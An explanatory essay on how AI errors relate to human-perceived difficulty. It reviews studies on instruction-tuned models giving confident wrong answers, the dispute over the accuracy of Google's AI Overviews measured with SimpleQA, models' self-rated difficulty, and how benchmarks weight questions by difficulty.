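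ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and current models make few errors on school mathematics, but on some other tasks AI errors still don't follow human difficulty. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. The models also succeeded on largely different problems, so a user who had learned one model's weaknesses would still know little about another's. These results don't show how often users ask for things that people find easy and models fail at.

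The Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, is at the other extreme. Helzerman et al. (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, found that difficulty scores assigned by people predicted contestants' results well but agreed poorly with measures of difficulty taken from language models. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers a general explanation for such mismatches. Models lack some of the abilities that people use to do these tasks, including keeping track of one's own knowledge, so human intuitions about how a model will do on the next task are badly wrong.

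Projection can still be a sensible way to start. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call it a bias, because most users know almost nothing about how a model works or what it learned from, but they do know how a person would perform. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the errors of projection but might take much longer to learn anything useful. People also project when a question has no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted an AI's choices partly from what people in general would choose and partly from what they themselves would choose. They projected their own choices onto the AI about as much as onto other people.

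In one version of Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the degree of projection depends on how much the user knows:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

Here *σ*<sub>s</sub>² measures how unreliable the user's evidence about the AI is, and *σ*<sub>H</sub>² measures how far the user thinks AI difficulty may differ from human difficulty. If the two are equal, *λ* is 0.5. If *σ*<sub>s</sub>² is nine times *σ*<sub>H</sub>², *λ* is 0.9, and the user judges almost entirely by what people find hard.

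### Rare questions that look easy

None of these experiments varied how often people ask a question or how often its subject appears in training text, so what follows about rare queries is an inference. Users have the least evidence about the kinds of question they seldom ask, so on this account human difficulty should influence their expectations most on those questions. Overtrust is most likely where a question looks easy but the training text hardly covers it, because the user will expect a right answer and the model will often lack one.

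Some questions that seem to need no expertise can be hard for a model because its training text may hardly contain the answer. A resident of a small town could say at once what day the market is, and the owner of a 1994 oven could say how to set its clock. A model that can't find the answer online may guess a plausible day or sequence of buttons.

A question about medieval Bulgaria is just as rare for most users, but it looks hard, so projection should make them more cautious. They may even be too cautious, as participants were about ChatGPT on the hardest mathematics problems. Most people couldn't say which country an obscure village is in, but language models often can from its name alone. Human projection therefore predicts too much trust on some rare questions and too little on others. We would not expect this difference if trust simply spread from common questions to all rare ones.

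The inference depends on what makes a question look easy. Dreyfuss and Raux defined difficulty as the share of people who get a question wrong. By that definition, the question about the market day is very hard, because almost nobody outside the town knows the answer. Users would instead have to judge difficulty by how simple the question would be for someone with the right information. That seems plausible for simple factual questions, but the mathematics experiments can't confirm it, because those problems included all the information needed to solve them.

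People do give AI easy-looking questions. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let participants choose whether to use a chatbot for short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. Participants used it for 38% of the easier tasks, while a separate group had predicted only 20%. The study concerned time and effort and didn't test whether people trusted wrong answers. But people who ask an AI to add two small numbers will presumably also ask it about market days.

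Apparent difficulty could also lead users to check the wrong answers. Checking only model A's rare questions saved the most time in the earlier example, but the user had to recognize which questions were rare. A user who checks whatever looks hard will look up the date of a Bulgarian battle, which the model may well know, and accept a wrong answer about which day a town holds its market.

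## Errors on easy questions and errors people miss on hard ones

Checking only what looks hard works well if a model is nearly always right on questions that look easy and people recognize its errors on the rest. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They scored 32 language models at each level of difficulty instead of averaging over all questions. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from the research collaboration BigScience. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores are out of date.

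### Five tasks on one scale

The models did five kinds of task. The numbers in the table are the percentages of people expected to fail, according to Zhou and colleagues' scale.

| Task | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24,427 + 7,120 (35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit number (99) |
| Anagrams | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| Geography | The largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | The largest city within 39 km of Akil (over 99) |
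| Science | What light does when it shines through a diamond (37) | Which chemicals are missing from a reaction (over 99) |
| Transformations | Extract the domain from an email address (39) | List a patient's drugs alphabetically from a long medical history (65) |

To build this scale, the researchers asked people how hard they expected such questions to be. They then looked for a measurable feature of each task that tracked those expectations. They chose the number of carries for addition, the number of letters for anagrams, and the obscurity of the city for geography. For transformations, they combined the length of the text with how much of it had to change. The science questions already had human difficulty ratings.

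The scale therefore measures how hard people expect a question to be, not how many get it wrong. Expected difficulty is arguably more useful for studying trust, because users have to decide which answers to check before they know how many people would get the question wrong.

The geography task is the most similar to rare queries, since its questions get harder as the city gets more obscure. People expected nearly everyone to get even the Toronto question wrong. This is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that a question about a small town's market day looks easy, because people may treat a factual question as hard whenever few would know the answer. But the geography questions also involve distances, and the participants were thinking about the average person, not an AI.

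Zhou and colleagues asked the models every question in 15 phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. For each task, they sorted the questions by difficulty into 30 equal-sized bands.

### Accuracy from easy to hard

Accuracy fell as questions got harder, with a high correlation in every case except the BLOOM models on addition. People's expectations were therefore a useful guide to where these models would fail. But the models also failed on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of them right, after correcting for lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

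Zhou and colleagues conclude that no range of difficulty was free of errors, although in their results GPT-4 was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. The difficulty bands are also relative to each task. If a question about Toronto scores 92 for difficulty, even the easiest geography questions may look hard to most people, and a model that misses one hasn't failed at something people would ordinarily call easy. Failures on short anagrams and simple changes to a text are better evidence that models make errors on easy questions.

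The researchers also measured how sharply difficulty separated a model's successes from its failures. A model would get a perfect score if it answered every question correctly up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions scored lower than "raw" models without that training.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Suppose a model gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, and its successor gets 80% and 60%. The successor is better, but a question's difficulty is a weaker predictor of whether it will answer wrongly. The paper's title calls newer models "less reliable", which refers partly to this loss of predictability. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used the earliest models for sums, because those models failed so often. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, so people had reason to use them as calculators and could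 then be misled by a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92".

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Zhou and colleagues counted three outcomes: correct, incorrect and avoided. Avoided answers include refusals, evasions and text that doesn't address the question. A score based only on correct answers can hide whether the remaining answers were incorrect or avoided.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
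| Correct, out of 100 questions | 40 | 60 |
| Avoided | 50 | 5 |
| Incorrect | 10 | 35 |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 80% | 63% |
| Share of failures that are wrong answers | 17% | 88% |

The newer model has the higher accuracy, but a user who gets an answer from it has less reason to believe that answer.

The real models changed in the same direction. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, an instruction-trained model from 2022, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5 and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family.

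Three LLaMA models and six BLOOM models came in both raw and instruction-trained versions, which allowed a fairer comparison of the two. The instruction-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Making models larger raised the share of correct answers but didn't reduce the share of wrong ones, because larger models attempted more questions.

Most of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it doesn't show that they could detect when a question was beyond their ability. Explicit admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of avoidance after training. Still, users can recognize irrelevant text as a failure more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

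The models also rarely declined hard questions much more often than easy ones. If they had declined mostly hard questions, users would have had a rough idea of what the models could and couldn't do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers had trained models to look diligent by penalizing answers that hedged. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary grading rewards guessing.

### How often people accept wrong answers

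In a second survey, participants judged whether a model's answer was correct, incorrect or avoided, or said they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, they typically mistook wrong answers for correct ones 10% to 40% of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Study* (2024) gives 10% for easy questions and 40% for hard ones, but this looks like a misreading of the range. Zhou and colleagues found that participants accepted errors rarely enough to be safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. On the other three tasks, participants accepted too many errors even on easy questions.

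A hard anagram can be easy to check. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can compare the letters. Most rare factual questions can't be checked this way. Someone who doesn't know the largest city near Akil, for example, has to look it up to tell whether an answer is right. Users may therefore correctly identify rare questions as risky and still be unable to find the errors by reading the answers.

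That is roughly what happened in the survey. People could recognize hard questions, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release for the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, stresses that participants often accepted wrong answers to hard questions even though they could have said they were unsure. Automation complacency is a poor explanation for this, since judging answers was their only task.

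These results are a problem for any organization that relies on a person to approve a model's answers, because reviewers remove only the errors they recognize. Suppose reviewers accept 20% of the wrong answers in the invented example. They will let through 2 errors per 100 questions from the older model and 7 from the newer one. The newer model also gives 20 more correct answers per 100 questions, so it is the better choice only if an undetected error does less than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good, ignoring the time reviewers spend on the errors they catch.

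Most of the participants, like many chatbot users, were not experts. A chemist reviewing answers about chemistry would presumably accept fewer errors.

### Replies and newer models

Outside researchers praised the study but questioned how far it still applied. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collects their reactions. In it, Pablo Haya Coll notes that the journal received the paper more than a year before publishing it. He gave some of the questions that GPT-4 had failed to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and saw a significant improvement. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubts that many people use language models for anagrams, sums or this kind of geography, which he considers particularly difficult for them.

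Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published notes on o1-preview and three other newer models, with dozens of examples of the same problems. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1-preview and a smaller version worked for more than 50 seconds, or even more than 100, and then gave a wrong answer without admitting difficulty. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problems, so the notes don't show how common such failures were.

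The original study also did not measure how often users encounter these errors. Zhou and colleagues had no data on how often people use each phrasing, and they sorted questions into bands by difficulty, not by how often people ask them.

Models have since improved. Some, such as Claude Opus 4.1 in Robertson and colleagues' test, decline to answer far more often than GPT-4 did. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, five recent models answered nearly every question correctly, but different models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest ones. A user who checks one model's answer against another's would miss such errors.

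Newer models also handle changes of wording better, but unevenly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten closely related versions of a request. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 83.1% to 40%. Progress seems slower on longer tasks. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and finds that recent gains in capability have made them only slightly more reliable.

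### Whether human difficulty still predicts errors

Recent studies mostly find that models do worse on what people find hard, but they also contain large exceptions. *The Shared Word* (2026) collected three human judgments on each of a set of Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles for which all three judgments were wrong and 46.8% of those for which all three were right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest setting, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three were wrong. Some of these puzzles may not be very hard, since there is a one-in-eight chance that three people will all fail a puzzle that half of people can solve. Even so, a user who expected GPT-5.6 Sol to fail on them would usually have been wrong.

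Models also miss some questions that most people get right. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that ask for words meeting spelling rules. More than 80% of people found "loll" and "illicit", while the models missed each word 98.3% of the time. The puzzles that were hard for one model also seemed to match those that were hard for other models more closely than those that were hard for people.

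Larger models may be more humanlike in some respects. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven sentence structures by how well people and models understood them, and the larger models' rankings were generally closer to the human one. The main difference was that garden-path sentences were relatively harder for models. These sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", lead the reader to an interpretation that later words rule out.

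*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of studies in which language models graded children's short answers, found no reliable relation between how well human graders agreed with each other and how well the models agreed with them. Answers that were harder for people to grade were therefore not reliably harder for the models. But disagreement between graders partly reflects vague grading rules, so this is weaker evidence about questions that have a definite answer.

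Some failures are so narrow that no difficulty scale would reveal them. Kim, Gu and colleagues varied the numbers in easy mathematics problems and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem, about 82% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, came from particular values, such as those that required multiplying 35 by 43. A person would find 35 × 43 about as hard as 36 × 43. A user could ask hundreds of similar questions without using the values that cause errors, and an evaluator who grouped all of these problems in one difficulty band would see only a high average.

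Researchers can rate each question on several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a follow-up led by Zhou, introduced a method for this called ADeLe. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), ADeLe labels each question with the levels of various abilities and kinds of knowledge needed to answer it correctly. Researchers can then see which demands a model fails to meet and predict its results on individual questions.

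### Models' own ratings of difficulty

When people can't tell which questions a model will get wrong, the model's own difficulty ratings may be little help. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics to 38 models. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between these ratings and accuracy was only −0.185.

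Models got about 67% of the problems right in each of the two groups they had rated easiest, 59% in the next group and 38% in the group they had rated hardest. They could therefore identify many of the hardest problems but couldn't rank the others well. The correlation may understate how well an individual model rates difficulty, because it pools 38 models that may use the ten-point scale differently.

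Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem, typically about 37 words long, which made a standard problem unusual without changing its answer. Accuracy fell by 12 points on average, and by more on problems that the models had rated easy (from 67% to 49%) than on those they had rated hard (from 38% to 32%). Part of this difference arose because the models had never solved many of the hard problems and so couldn't do worse on them. Leaving those cases out weakened the link between rated difficulty and the drop in accuracy by about a quarter and made it only marginally significant. The models also rated the altered problems as slightly easier than the originals, though this could be due to chance.

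Models do better when they rate themselves after answering. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated their confidence, their ability and the effort the question took, among other things. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On a subset of tasks, when one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers was paired with one of its wrong ones, the correct answer had the better ability rating about 89% of the time. This is an easier test than Akimitsu's, because the tasks ranged from translating proverbs to advanced physics, and a model can do well partly by recognizing which kinds of task it is bad at.

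Bhattacharyya and colleagues then let models decline hard questions. Claude got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it answered, and this rose to 39.4% if it first considered how much effort the question would take. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.0%, because it seldom declined the questions it would get wrong. Its ratings were still informative about its errors, so a developer could show the ratings to users or withhold poorly rated answers, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer.

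A model's rating of its own effort was most informative for problems that require reasoning. For factual recall, its ratings of its confidence and ability more often worked better, since a model can produce a wrong date as effortlessly as a right one. For questions about obscure subjects, a developer would therefore do better to ask the model how confident it is than how hard it had to work.

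## The dispute over the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews

Google starts many of its search results pages with an AI Overview, a short answer that its Gemini models write from web pages. In April 2026, The New York Times reported that these overviews were right about nine times out of ten, and that Google was therefore giving tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, relied on an analysis by a start-up called Oumi. Using 4,326 searches from a benchmark called SimpleQA, Oumi found that 85% of answers were correct in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Google replied that the test didn't reflect what people search for.

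### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 to test how well language models answer short factual questions and whether they can identify the questions they can't answer correctly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and which US station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. Question writers had to make sure that each question had a single answer that would never change. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept a question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

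The writers also saw how four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered each question. If all four were right, the writer had to discard the question and try another. This rule favored obscure facts, which models learn less well. GPT-4o got 38% of the final set right.

The rule for choosing SimpleQA questions selected ones that are hard to answer from memory, but an AI Overview can search the web. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's designers intended it for models without internet access. A question that GPT-4 couldn't answer from memory may take only one search to answer, so SimpleQA is probably much easier for AI Overviews than for the models that OpenAI first tested.

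To estimate how many of the official answers were wrong, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as incorrect. On inspection, 15 were mistakes by the grader and 13 were mistakes by the third person, which left 28 questions with real problems. One was about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at an exhibition, but the car had appeared there in two different years. Wei and colleagues conclude that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

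### How Oumi graded the overviews

Oumi entered the questions into Google with software that imitates a person using a browser. When an overview appeared, the software took a screenshot, converted it to text and collected the passages the overview linked to. If no overview appeared, it waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. GPT-5 then compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer. HallOumi++, a model Oumi built to detect unsupported claims, checked each sentence against the linked passages.

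About 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews contained the correct answer. According to the Times, the share of correct answers that their sources did not fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 39%, even though accuracy improved.

The test of correctness was much more lenient than the test of support. An overview that gave the right birth date but the wrong birthplace counted as correct if the question was about the date, while a single unsupported aside kept an overview from counting as fully supported. A claim marked unsupported could still be true, and could even appear elsewhere on the linked page, because HallOumi++ was given only the page's title, its address and the passage the link pointed to. Counting individual claims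 gives a less alarming result, with 67% supported.

The 91% may also come from far fewer than 4,326 overviews, because Oumi analyzed only those in which every link led to a specific passage it could find. The Times mentions 5,380 cited sources, which would be little more than one per search, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found a median of eight links per overview. However, the 5,380 may count each source only once, and overviews may cite fewer sources for simple factual questions.

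Oumi reports that a person checked a small sample of both AI graders' decisions. In its example of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This doesn't show how well HallOumi handles inaccurate overviews, or how often the other grader misjudged correctness. Oumi calls that other grader GPT-5 when describing the experiment and GPT-4 when describing the check. If that grader had marked 2% of correct answers as wrong, grading mistakes would account for nearly two of the nine percentage points of error.

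A later check suggests Oumi's figures for support may be too low. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues compared the public version of HallOumi with human judgments of 100 statements from AI Overviews. HallOumi's results matched the human judgments on 81. In 16 of the 19 mismatches, people thought the source supported the statement, but HallOumi classified it as unsupported. HallOumi++, a newer model, may be more accurate.

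Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building AI models, and its article about the study promotes the platform and offers readers free credits. Oumi also makes a tool to detect unsupported claims, so finding a high rate of them is good publicity. The article's title calls 50% of AI Overviews untrustworthy, although Oumi's definition and its figure of 39% imply 61%. Commercial bias is less of a concern for the accuracy figure, because that figure depends on OpenAI's questions and an OpenAI grader, and the Times had asked for the analysis.

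### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". According to Oumi, Google said it prefers SimpleQA Verified, a version that Google's researchers made.

For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also balanced the topics and corrected some answers. When 1,218 questions remained, they compared the official answers with other sources and removed 145 questions (12%) because the answers were ambiguous or the sources conflicted.

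The original set probably has a smaller share of questions with wrong official answers. Haas and colleagues had earlier favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a model is especially likely to be marked wrong when the official answer is itself wrong. But even if only 3% of the questions are faulty, as OpenAI estimated, they could account for up to a third of the overviews' apparent errors, since the overviews scored 91%.

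Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two benchmarks. In the published results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1% on SimpleQA and 55.6% on SimpleQA Verified. But the scores are similar partly because Google's researchers made SimpleQA Verified harder after cleaning it. Removing doubtful questions and accepting a range of numerical answers had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 58.4%. The researchers then dropped questions that all the leading models got right, which lowered it to 55.6%. These scores also come from models without web search. A 3-point difference is small for a model that misses 45% of questions, but it equals a third of the errors of a system that misses 9%.

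Google's other objection also applies to SimpleQA Verified. One of its questions asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season, which very few people can have searched for. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another Google benchmark that starts from questions of interest to many users but, like SimpleQA Verified, keeps only those that are difficult for models. A set filtered this way no longer represents what users ask, even if every question in it came from a user.

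Haas and colleagues report that models with access to tools such as search do almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. AI Overviews also use search, so their 9% error rate needs explaining. Faulty questions and grading may account for part of it, but some errors were real. In one of the Times's examples, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

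### From 9% to 51 million errors an hour

The estimate of tens of millions of errors an hour comes from applying the 9% error rate to all of Google's searches, of which there are more than 5 trillion a year:

$$\frac{5\ \text{trillion} \times 0.09}{8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx 51\ \text{million an hour}$$

This falsely assumes that every search produces an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half do and arrives at 616 million errors a day, or about 26 million an hour. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found overviews on a similar share, 51.5%, of a representative set of 5,000 real queries in December 2025, but on only 8.1% of trending queries. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of the following spring's trending queries, about half of which concerned sports,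 and on 64.7% of the trending queries phrased as questions.

The estimate also assumes that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. The table shows how much the result depends on both assumptions. The 3% and 1% error rates are invented.

| Share of searches with an overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million an hour | 17 million | 5.7 million |
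| 51.5% | 26 million | 8.8 million | 2.9 million |
| 13.7% | 7.0 million | 2.3 million | 0.8 million |

The error rate on ordinary searches could well be below 9%. Many people look up a fact that appears on thousands of pages, or type a company's name just to reach its website. Google also says it shows overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality. Oumi repeated a search whenever no overview appeared, so it may have collected some that a person searching once would not have seen.

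But ordinary searches can also be harder than SimpleQA. Its questions are precise, and at least two websites support each answer. Real queries may be vague, contain a false assumption or concern events from the same day. The Times article begins with a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. Many people must have searched for the same thing, but SimpleQA could not include that question because every question had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

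The figure of 51 million is therefore not a credible estimate of how many wrong answers Google gives. The true number could still be in the millions, mainly because Google handles about 570 million searches an hour. A large total is little help in deciding how far to trust a single overview. It also doesn't show whether people would do better without overviews, and The Decoder notes that the study didn't make that comparison.

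### Studies of other queries

*Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of AI overviews with that of ordinary search results, though not for Google. It tested Baidu, Bing and Sogou on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs. When the AI overviews gave a definite answer, they were right about 74% of the time, and so was a simulated user who accepted the first definite answer in the ordinary results. Counting indefinite answers as errors reduced accuracy to between 56% and 61% for the overviews and between 62% and 72% for the ordinary results.

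These results are evidence against assuming that real queries are always easier than SimpleQA's. However, they don't show how Google would have done, and more than half of the questions were about health. An AI model also wrote the official answers from a passage about each question, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in those answers.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries on Google in March and April 2026 and divided the overviews into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%. The researchers couldn't read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Both figures are much lower than the third of claims that Oumi found unsupported, probably in part because Xu and colleagues checked whole pages, not only the linked passages.

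The type of question also seems to affect how well the answers are sourced. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues ran 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements the researchers could check. For trending health queries, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages supported 94.8% of claims. Part of this gap comes from the different methods, but the questions also differed in length. Half of the HealthBench questions had more than 30 words, while about two-thirds of the trending queries had only two or three. Quoting only one of these studies could make Google's health answers seem either well sourced or badly sourced.

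How well an overview's sources support its statements is also a poor measure of its accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no relationship between these grades and how well the sources supported the statements. For some questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care, found that the AI Overview and the other highlighted answer on the same page were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This means that Google often gives at least one poor answer on these subjects, but the poor answer may not be the overview.

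None of these studies compares accuracy on frequent and rare searches. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their trending queries may not represent rare ones.

### What would settle the dispute

Testing a representative sample of Google searches would answer Google's objection and show how many errors people receive. But the average score, like the averages for the imaginary models A and B, would not show accuracy on rare searches. If 5% of the sample were rare searches and the overall score were 98%, accuracy on the rare ones could be anywhere from 60% to 100%.

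SimpleQA is a better guide to rare searches because most of its questions are about niche subjects, according to Haas and colleagues. A score of 91% suggests that overviews are fairly reliable on obscure facts that at least two websites record. It is much weaker evidence of their reliability on facts that are hardly recorded anywhere, such as the market day in a small town.

To settle both questions, Google would have to draw searches from its logs separately for each band of frequency, including the roughly 15% of daily searches that it has never seen before. Graders would then need to assess the overview that each user actually saw, because the same search can produce a different answer seconds later. The total number of errors would follow from the results for each band *k*:

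$$\text{errors per hour} = \text{searches per hour} \times \sum_k s_k\,o_k\,e_k$$

Here *s*<sub>k</sub> is the band's share of searches, *o*<sub>k</sub> is the share of those searches that show an overview, and *e*<sub>k</sub> is the share of those overviews that are wrong. The value of *e*<sub>k</sub> for the rarest band would show how far to trust an overview on an unusual question. Outside researchers can measure some of these values for trending searches, which Google publishes, but only Google has the logs needed to measure them for rare searches.

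## The difficulty of questions in 25 benchmarks

Outside researchers can't see how often people ask a question, but they can measure how hard it is for models. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues did this for 25 popular benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, following instructions and tasks for AI agents. They measured difficulty for AI, whereas Zhou and colleagues' bands reflect how hard people expect a question to be.

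Sun and colleagues treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions over difficulty. Each of its *n* questions has a difficulty *z* between 0 and 1 and counts equally. If *s*(*z*) is a model's chance of solving a question of difficulty *z*, its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(z_i)$$

A benchmark with 400 easy questions and 100 hard ones gives easy questions 80% of the weight, whether or not its makers intended this.

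### Estimating difficulty

Sun and colleagues ran 12 open models, with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, on the 21 benchmarks without agent tasks. To cover a wide range of ability, they divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers, picked one model at random from each, and added one more from the top and one from the bottom. Each model tried each question 32 times on four small sets of competition mathematics, 8 times on four larger mathematics sets and 4 times on the rest. For the four agent benchmarks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models, with one attempt per task.

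They then fitted the one-parameter version of IRT, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a model of ability 1 solves a question in 24 of 32 attempts, or 75%. The formula gives 75% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1.1, so the question's estimated difficulty is −0.1. If the model had solved it only 8 times, the estimate would be 2.1. The models' abilities aren't known in advance, so the fitting procedure estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best explain all the results. The researchers then rescaled the difficulties so that each benchmark's easiest question is at 0 and its hardest is at 1.

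Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to a simple failure rate because a question's difficulty should also depend on the ability of the models that fail it. But when every model tries every question equally often, the one-parameter version gives two questions with the same overall success rate the same difficulty, whichever models solved them, apart from a correction for guessing on multiple-choice questions. IRT does change how far apart questions are in difficulty.

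The difficulty estimates hardly depended on any single model. When the researchers left out one of the 12 models and refitted the formula, the new estimates had an average correlation of 0.99 with the originals, and 0.91 in the worst case.

It is less clear whether one ability per model is enough. Sun and colleagues tried versions of IRT with two or three, but most of these didn't produce stable estimates, perhaps because 12 models are too few. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model with the lower overall score did better on an individual question in 26% of comparisons. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, it did so in only 4%. Chance explains some of this difference, since each model tried each MedQA question only four times, but we would also expect such a difference if different models know different medical facts.

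### When the mix of questions changes the ranking

Suppose that model C is better than model D on easy questions and worse on the rest. Suppose also that most questions in the benchmark are easy, but only half of those in the evaluator's target distribution are.

| | Easy (difficulty 0) | Medium (0.5) | Hard (1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C correct | 95% | 70% | 45% | |
| Model D correct | 85% | 75% | 65% | |
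| Benchmark's mix | 70% | 20% | 10% | C 85%, D 81% |
| Target mix | one third | one third | one third | C 70%, D 75% |

Model C leads by 4 points on the benchmark, but model D leads by 5 on the target. Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a distortion can be:

$$|\text{lead on benchmark} - \text{lead on target}| \le L \times W$$

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to turn one mix into the other. *L* is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. The result follows because moving a question changes the lead on it by at most *L* times the distance moved, so the average lead changes by at most *L* times the average distance.

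In the example, model C's lead falls from +10 points on easy questions to −20 on hard ones, so *L* is 30 points. Matching the benchmark's mix to the target's requires replacing easier questions with harder ones, which raises the average difficulty from 0.2 to 0.5, so *W* is 0.3. The limit is 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, which equals the actual distortion. If model D had led by more than 9 points on the target, with the same *L* and *W*, it would also have led on the benchmark.

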